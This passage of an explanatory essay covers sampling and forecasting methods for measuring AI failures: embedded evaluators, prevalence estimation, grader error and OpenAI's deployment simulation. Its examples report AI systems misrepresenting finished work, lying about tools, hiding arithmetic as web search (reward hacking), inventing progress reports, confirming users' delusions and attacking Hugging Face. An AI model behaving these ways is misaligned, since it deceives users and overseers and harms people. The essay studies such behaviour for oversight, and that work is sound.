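| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
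| 100 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 100 |

For 100 coins, the remedy is ten times too wide. A dishonest master could aim for 99.2 grains per coin instead of 100. A batch of 100 would then be about 80 grains short, which is 20 grains inside the limit. That margin is four standard deviations, so he would fail only about one trial in 30,000. On a million coins he would keep 800,000 grains of gold, or about 1,670 troy ounces. With a remedy of 10 grains, he would fail almost every time.

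Weighing the coins one by one would also have exposed him if the inspectors had counted how many were too light. About a third of his coins would weigh less than 99 grains, compared with one in 44 of an honest master's.

The square-root rule is too strict if coins share an error. If a mint's reference weight is 0.2 grains too light, every coin will be 0.2 grains too light, and a batch of 100 will be 20 grains short even though nobody has cheated. Shared errors grow in proportion to the number of coins, so a fair remedy for 100 coins would have been somewhat more than 10 grains, but still far below 100 unless the mint's equipment was very bad.

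It is less certain that masters exploited the gap. Stigler writes that "a limited amount of evidence" suggests they did so gradually, as they learned how far they could safely lower the weight. His example is English testimony that the French did it, and he suspects that the French said the same about the English. Accusations between rivals are poor evidence, but the trials could not settle the matter either, because a careful cheat would have passed them too.

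### Who draws the sample

A well-chosen tolerance is of little use if the people being inspected can pick the coins. In 1280 the master and the changer mixed the coins together, and Stigler thinks such suspicious parties would have accepted only a draw that looked random to them. Congress was more trusting and let the Mint's own treasurer choose the pieces and keep them until the day of the test, though outside officials watched the assay.

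Outside evaluators of AI systems depend on the developer in the same way, because the developer holds the models, the training records and the conversations. Until recently, developers often gave them only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the most serious failures can happen while a company is still training a model or using it internally. It gives the example of a problem that arose long before there was a finished model to test, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

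Developers could also control what evaluators published. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). Anthropic could also veto or redact any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A statement that nothing was removed is reassuring about one review but not about reviews in general. If a company vetoed two unfavourable reviews out of ten, the public would see eight favourable ones, and the reviewers could truthfully write in all eight that the company had removed nothing.

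In September 2026 both companies promised oversight closer to a resident inspector's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow models through training and talk to staff. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

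Anthropic's arrangement with METR began first. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in them.

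Two METR reports from 5 November show how much a company can withhold even without a veto. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore cannot check much of the basis for METR's conclusions, though METR could still publish the main ones about risk and say which kinds of evidence were missing. METR could also disagree with the company in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

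OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

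Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected mainly to the limits on access. Assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics are right to worry more about access than about redaction, because an evaluator can still base its conclusions on evidence it has seen but may not publish.

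METR's planned work at OpenAI shows the difference between drawing a sample and choosing what to draw it from. OpenAI has chosen its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. According to Mowshowitz, METR can sample saved versions of the model, training transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. A random sample of those records could support an estimate of how often the model misbehaved during that run, but not during other runs.

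Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the tightest restrictions. OpenAI approves the staff who take part in the six-week pilot and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. It can report a serious fault in one to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

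## Counting rare harms in live traffic

A company that runs a chatbot or a social network can sample what its own system has done without anyone's permission. It holds records of nearly every message or view, all from real use, and sampling them is the closest AI equivalent to assaying coins in circulation. But a harm may appear in only one record in a thousand or ten thousand, and the company needs a grader good enough to recognise it.

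### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest is a site where people save and share images called pins. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has measured harmful content daily for more than a year. It defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy, so a pin with a million views counts a million times as much as a pin with one. Counting user reports would be cheaper, but many people don't report what they see, especially if they went looking for it, and confirmed reports at Pinterest correlate only weakly with prevalence.

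A plain random sample would contain almost nothing but harmless pins, so Pinterest samples suspicious ones more heavily and then corrects for this. Models that already help enforce the site's rules give each pin a risk score. A pin without a score gets a default, such as the day's median, which keeps new content in the sampling frame. In the simplest version, the software multiplies the score by the pin's views to get a sampling weight, and the pin's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Adding a small constant to every score keeps that chance above zero, because no later correction can make up for pins the sampler could never draw.

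A language model then labels the selected pins. It receives the policy, the image and the pin's title and description, and returns a verdict with a short reason. The risk score does not affect the verdict.

The last step is *inverse-probability weighting*, in which each item counts in proportion to one divided by its chance of selection. Let C be a pin's views, Y be 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if it does not, and p be its chance of selection on each draw. Then

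prevalence = Σ( C × Y / p ) / Σ( C / p )

where both sums run over the sampled pins. The top is proportional to the day's violating views and the bottom to all its views, and the constant of proportion cancels.

Suppose a million pins had one view each. The risk model gives 10,000 of them a high score, and 1,000 of those violate the policy. Of the 990,000 with a low score, 99 do. The true prevalence is 1,099 in a million, or 0.11%. Pinterest draws 40,000 pins and gives each high-scoring pin 99 times the chance of a low-scoring one, so about half the draws come from each group. A typical sample contains 2,000 violations with high scores and 2 with low scores. Without weighting, that would suggest a prevalence of 5%, which is 45 times too high. With weighting, each low-scoring pin counts 99 times as much as a high-scoring one:

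(2,000 + 2 × 99) / (20,000 + 20,000 × 99) = 2,198 / 2,000,000 = 0.11%

A plain random sample of the same size would contain only about 44 violations. Its standard error would be 0.017 percentage points, compared with 0.007 for the weighted sample, and it would need to be five times as large to be as precise.

The gain in precision depends on how many violations receive low risk scores. If 990 of the low-scoring pins violated the policy instead of 99, the weighted sample would still contain 25 times as many violations as a plain one, but its estimate would be no more precise. Nearly all the uncertainty would come from the 20 or so low-scoring violations that each count 99 times. In production, Pinterest's method raised the share of violations in its samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 for three policies. Those figures are good evidence that the scores help find violations, but they don't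 show how much precision Pinterest gained. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that a few heavily weighted pins can move a day's estimate.

One safeguard is to reserve part of the sample for plain random draws, as *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) does when estimating statistics about online comments. If a fifth of the draws are plain, every comment is at least a fifth as likely to be drawn as it would be in a plain random sample. The variance is then at most about five times that of plain sampling, however misleading the scores are.

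OpenAI has a related tool for conversations. LASER, which stands for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively, combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Sorting conversations by their embeddings with a classifier takes far less compute than having a language model read them all. Such a sample is enough for finding failures, but a developer who wants to estimate a rate from it also needs to know each conversation's chance of selection.

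### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

A chatbot's records contain two things to measure, because a conversation has a user's messages in it as well as the model's replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gives figures for both. The figures for users cover three kinds of distress:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
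|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. On that figure, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million showed signs of emotional attachment. Some people belong to more than one group, so these numbers can't be added to get a total.

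These figures don't measure how well ChatGPT behaved. A user who describes a suicide plan counts in the table whether ChatGPT replies with a crisis line number or encourages the plan. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people among 800 million would have been unwell anyway.

OpenAI reported changes in the model's behaviour but gave no starting rates. It estimated that its latest update to GPT-5 had reduced the share of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations, 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, so readers can't tell from the percentage how often ChatGPT answers a suicidal person badly.

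OpenAI did publish absolute scores for deliberately difficult test conversations, with more than 1,000 for each kind of distress. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Failures therefore fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. OpenAI warned that the error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. For mental health, the improvement was also much larger on the test than OpenAI found in real conversations.

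### Messages, conversations and people

In OpenAI's table, the share of weekly users is three to seven times the share of messages, and accuracy does not explain the gap. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations of ten messages, and 10 of the 100,000 messages show signs of a crisis.

| Where the 10 messages occur | Per message | Per conversation | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one conversation | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
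| In ten conversations of one user | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| In one conversation each of ten users | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The rate per user can be 10 to 100 times the rate per message, depending on how harmful messages cluster among users. The rate per user also rises with the length of the period, because more people will have at least one harmful conversation in a month than in a week.

Given the total number of messages, one can estimate how many flagged messages there are per flagged user. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 22 a week for each of 800 million users. Among 100,000 users, 70 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The whole group would send about 2.2 million messages a week, and 0.01% of those would be about 220, or three for each of the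 70. The rounding of 0.01% alone means the answer could be anything from under two to nearly five. The same calculation fails for suicide, because OpenAI's count of users included only explicit signs, while its count of messages also included implicit ones.

Planners of crisis services would want the rate per user, but estimating how many replies need extra checks takes the rate per message. Pinterest's share of views is closer to the rate per message. Dobi and colleagues call the per-user measure *user reach*, the share of a day's users who saw at least one violating pin. They leave it to future work because it requires records grouped by user, which could be collected, for example, by sampling users and then sampling views from each user's record.

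### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Some harms build up over many messages and are hard to see in any one of them, so the whole conversation is a better unit to count. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses this unit to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person deeply values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each of these outcomes.

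A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims, so that a refusal to help with a crime would not be counted as disempowerment. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure.

About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a government plot. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In one common pattern involving actions, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words unchanged, and came back for the next message.

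The study also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. It found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these are probably lower bounds, because a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

These rates reflect both user and model behaviour. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, describes the user, and the study found it in about one conversation in 300. Severe reality distortion describes mainly the model, since the definition requires Claude to confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information. The definitions for values and actions depend mostly on how much the user delegates to Claude, so either rate could rise because users became more dependent, even if Claude answered everyone exactly as before.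 Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion is a share of conversations in which the model did something wrong, so it should not be compared with OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, which is a share of people who showed symptoms.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up roughly 40% of the traffic.

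Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had left feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The timing is only weak evidence that those models caused the rise, because the kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed over the same year. The researchers did not attribute the rise to any model.

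With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is a minor concern, since the 95% interval around 0.076% extends only about 0.004 percentage points either way. Labeling errors are a bigger concern. In tests against human ratings, the screening model kept almost 90% of conversations with at least one moderate or severe rating, so the study probably missed some cases. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but a grader could meet that standard while calling every moderate case severe, which would greatly inflate the severe rate.

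### False alarms at low prevalence

A yes-or-no grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean cases it passes. Suppose 10 conversations in 100,000 contain a certain harm, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%. It flags 9 of the 10 real cases. It also flags 0.05% of the 99,990 clean ones, which is 50. The total of 59 is almost six times the true number, and only 15% of the flagged conversations are real cases. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote to its mental-health figures. It compared its system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate.

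If the analyst knows the grader's error rates, a formula can correct the count. With a true rate of p, the flagged rate is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Here it gives (0.00059 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9995 − 1), or 0.00009 / 0.8995, which is 10 per 100,000, as it should be. But the answer is extremely sensitive to the figure for specificity:

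| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.96% | 21 |
| 99.95% (correct) | 10 |
| 99.94% | −1 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the grader's measured specificity can double the estimate or make it negative. To measure specificity even that closely, with 95% confidence, people would have to check the grader's work on about 190,000 clean conversations.

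Having people recheck only the conversations that the grader flags usually takes less work. In a million conversations, the grader in this example would flag about 590, and reviewers would confirm 90. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives 100 real cases, or 10 per 100,000. The analyst no longer needs to know the grader's specificity but still needs its sensitivity, and estimating sensitivity means searching for missed cases among the conversations that the grader passed. Rechecking also requires people to read private conversations and agree about what they find. Reviewers can disagree, as Hamilton's assays did. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

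Pinterest prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and monitor the language model's labelling errors separately. It tests the model on expert-labelled content and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. This is a reasonable choice for a company that mostly wants to detect change. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%.

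False alarms can also hide a change. If the true rate in the example halved from 10 to 5 per 100,000, the flagged rate would fall only from 59 to about 54.5, or 8%. Sampling suspicious items more heavily does not solve this. In the earlier example with a million pins, a labeller with 99.95% specificity would wrongly flag about 10 of the low-scoring pins in the sample. Each would count 99 times, raising the estimate from 0.11% to 0.16%. Dobi and colleagues report that for many policies, daily fluctuations come less from sampling error than from inconsistent labels and shifts in the topics people look at, and labelling more pins would not remove either.

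OpenAI gave no sensitivity, specificity, sample sizes or intervals for its estimates of users in distress. A grader with a specificity of 99.99% would flag 0.01% of messages, the figure OpenAI published, even if nobody using ChatGPT had psychosis or mania. The figure may still be right, since OpenAI may have rechecked or corrected it, but outsiders cannot tell. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Error rates for the graders would make any prevalence figures in it far more useful.

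### Finding failures from users' reactions

A grader can count only what it has been told to look for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) started from users' responses to try to find failures that nobody at OpenAI had listed in advance. Reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood had worsened. They then judged whether ChatGPT had caused the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar cases.

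A test designer might not think of some of these failures. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT, without asking what the user meant, wrote one that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and lost everything. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and made up progress reports for hours. A third user became annoyed because ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer of further help. Each of those messages was harmless by itself, so a grader that saw one reply at a time would have passed them all.

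Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. That makes them a good place to search, but most violations could still be elsewhere. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Then about 2 violations are in that group and 9 are outside it.

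The failures in that group are also unlikely to be typical. A deleted spreadsheet makes people angry at once, whereas a convincing false answer may please them. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A search that begins with unhappy users will tend to miss such harms. What it does find can depend on chance. In Sheahan's example, ChatGPT had helped a user write increasingly desperate requests for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam, and the search found the conversation only because the user's pleas for money looked like real distress.

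Sheahan tested the judges on a set of conversations in which problems were more common than in real traffic. Newer models did better, with GPT-5 ahead of OpenAI's older o3 and o1. Such a test is suitable for ranking judges, but it overstates how often their flags would be correct in ordinary use. For example, if half the conversations in a test set contain a failure, about 95% of the flags from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will be correct. If only one in a thousand contains a failure, less than 2% of the same judge's flags will be correct.

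A search of this kind can therefore show that a failure exists, and often why it happened, but the number of examples it finds is a poor estimate of how common the failure is. To get a rate, OpenAI would have to define the failure, such as code that deletes data without warning, and have a grader apply that definition to a random sample of all coding conversations, including those that ended well. OpenAI could use the same definition to forecast a new model's failure rate before release.

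## Forecasting a new model's failures from earlier conversations

Developers can sample a model's live traffic only after release, when its failures have already reached users. But people will probably ask a new model for much the same things as they asked the old one for, so OpenAI's *deployment simulation* takes real conversations with the old model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the failures. Williams and colleagues tested how well those counts forecast the failure rates that OpenAI measured after release.

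Deployment simulation takes q, the mix of conversations, from the old model's traffic, and f, the chance of failure in each kind of conversation, from the new model. The forecast can therefore be wrong if users bring different conversations to the new model, or if the new model behaves differently in the simulation than in ChatGPT.

### The five steps

The team first draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps the conversation up to and including each chosen message (the conversation prefix) and discards the rest. Because the team samples messages rather than conversations, longer conversations are more likely to be included, and the resulting rates are per reply.

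Next, the new model answers each prefix in a setting as close to ChatGPT as the team can make it. It writes only one reply, so the simulation can't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done later in the conversation. In early experiments, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. The earlier replies in each prefix come from the old model, so the new one continues a conversation it might have handled differently from the start.

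In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that are not yet on OpenAI's list, and the team adds any it finds. In the fourth, the team freezes the grader's instructions for every kind of failure and has the grader label the simulated replies. The share it flags is the forecast. In the fifth, after release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates. The instructions are frozen beforehand because the team might otherwise adjust them, even without meaning to, until the rates agreed.

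Williams and colleagues write a simulation as an arrow from the model that writes the reply to the model whose traffic supplied the prefixes. Thus 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2. For a failure of kind c, r_c(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate in that simulation and r_c(5.4) is the rate when people really use GPT-5.4. The forecast is simply that the two will be equal:

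r_c(5.4) ≈ r_c(5.4 → 5.2)

### How the team tested it

The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in the test came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. OpenAI keeps the raw text of this reasoning private.

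The team tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with a violent crime. The other nine concerned the model's own conduct and reasoning, such as claiming to have finished work that it had not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and for those nine it also read the chain of thought. For example, it counted a *fabricated fact* only if the model stated something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it was untrue. Honest mistakes and inventions that left no trace in the reasoning did not count.

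The sampling frame left out business accounts and conversations with attachments, among other traffic. A forecast for misrepresented work is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a law firm uploads 200 pages of contracts and asks for a summary. The check after release can't reveal this bias, because the team left the same traffic out of both samples.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and statistical tests in a public archive in early March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the final forecasts were still blind to the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

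### Predicting the direction of change

A developer about to release a model mainly wants to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI publishes scores on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. When a failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

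Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. In a summary for an online forum, Williams and colleagues attributed them to the GPT-5.4 study, but the paper lists the 13 cases across three releases, with only four from GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. If small changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 out of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation did better in every version of the comparison, but the gap of 38 percentage points probably overstates its advantage.

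Some of the changes may also have been due to chance. Extremism rose to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1 and fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2. In samples of about 200,000 replies, that is a drop from roughly four cases to two.

The team also tested forecasts of the rates themselves. To convert Challenging Prompts scores into rates, they fitted a line for each kind of failure to the scores and real rates of only three earlier models, with both on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000. The simulation had forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation was closer than the line for six of the nine kinds of content that Challenging Prompts cover (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected a programming error in the comparison after seeing the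 outcomes.

### Compared with assuming no change

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a failure with a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

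However, a high correlation was easy to achieve, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every release. Any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well with the outcome. One such forecast, which takes no work, is that each failure will be as common in the new model as in the old one. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

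The team's registered test gave the same verdict. It scored each forecast by how improbable the forecast made the actual result. If the forecast rate is p and the grader finds K failures in N replies, the score is

−[ K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p) ] / N

and a lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). In other words, if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

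The table shows some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
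| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Three kinds of failure largely decided the average score. The simulation gained a great deal on lying about tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and lost again on calculator hacking. The score gives common failures the most weight, so the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts counted more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The registered data had also mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Before that correction, the simulation had appeared slightly ahead overall, but the difference was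 not statistically significant.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of 11 comparisons when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of 9 when it changed less. Grouping the comparisons this way favours the simulation in the first group and the assumption of no change in the second, because that assumption is always off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. Nobody knows before release which group a failure will fall into.

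A developer knows which changes the simulation predicts. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five were right about the direction, including the study's best result, in which GPT-5.4 lied about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. Assuming no change would have missed this increase. The other three forecasts predicted large falls in harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but all three became more common. For a safety forecast, this is a worse mistake than wrongly predicting a rise.

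Part of the trouble is a consistent bias in the simulation. When the team simulated GPT-5.2, for which it already had real data, it got a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000 instead of the true 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 was therefore a sign of almost no change, not of a fall by a third. One remedy is to compare one simulation with another and apply the ratio to the old model's real rate:

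56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4

That is much closer to the actual 63.4. But the correction does not always help. For non-violent wrongdoing, it would have made a nearly perfect forecast too low by a factor of 1.4.

OpenAI has since begun reporting its forecasts this way. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, with a simulation of GPT-5.5. It predicts that Sol will produce 40% more disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. OpenAI's significance test would wrongly flag up to one in ten types of failure whose rate had not changed, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many at once, so one or two of the reported changes may be noise.

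### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and behaves as though it had searched the web. The answer may well be correct, but a user who sees what looks like a search will think the model found a source. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to do whatever earns a good score in training instead of what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

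For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why such errors arose, the team ran one more simulation after release, 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. The mix of conversations was now right, so any remaining gap from GPT-5.4's real rate had to come from the simulated environment. The difference between 5.4 → 5.4 and 5.4 → 5.2 came from the change in conversations. The two parts multiply to give the whole error:

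r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [ r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) ]

The first bracket is the error from the environment, and the second is the error from the conversations. They can offset each other, as Hamilton's errors in weight and fineness did. If only half of a model's failures appear in the environment, and the old conversations lead to twice as many failures as the new ones will, the two errors cancel and the forecast is correct by chance.

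The team found that with a perfect environment, the largest error for any of the 20 failures would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least eight. The environment was also the main cause of most of the other large errors.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that runs ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools also cause difficulty, because a web search or a file may return something different when the model tries it again weeks later. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so it would be especially sensitive to either problem, though the team did not trace the exact cause.

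The change in conversations mattered less, probably because the GPT-5 releases were only months apart and people used them in similar ways. A model with an important new ability could attract quite different requests, and these results don't show that the method would work in that case. Rates also varied from week to week within a single release, so the team thinks using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

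An unfaithful environment is the easier problem to manage, because a developer can measure it before release by simulating the old model and comparing the results with that model's real traffic. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5. For disallowed content, the simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2, and the differences were mostly consistent with chance. For misconduct, the median factor was 1.5, and several differences were too large to be chance. OpenAI also reported no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but an earlier version of the simulation missed about 95% of this behaviour, so real traffic would be much better evidence.

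Calculator hacking, the only significant new kind of failure that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases, was also the main test of the audit for new failures. The audit would have found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release. But the team ran the audit after the release, when it already knew about the behaviour, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misconduct in the study. So Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence that the audit is sensitive enough.

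The team also registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misconduct in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of the real conversations found none. The threshold comes from a calculation like the rule of three. A kind of failure with a rate of 0.00286% should occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of fewer than ten cases is 0.5%. If there were ten such kinds of failure, the chance that any of them would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The conclusion depends on the audit detecting every kind of failure that occurs at least ten times, which the team assumed but did not test.

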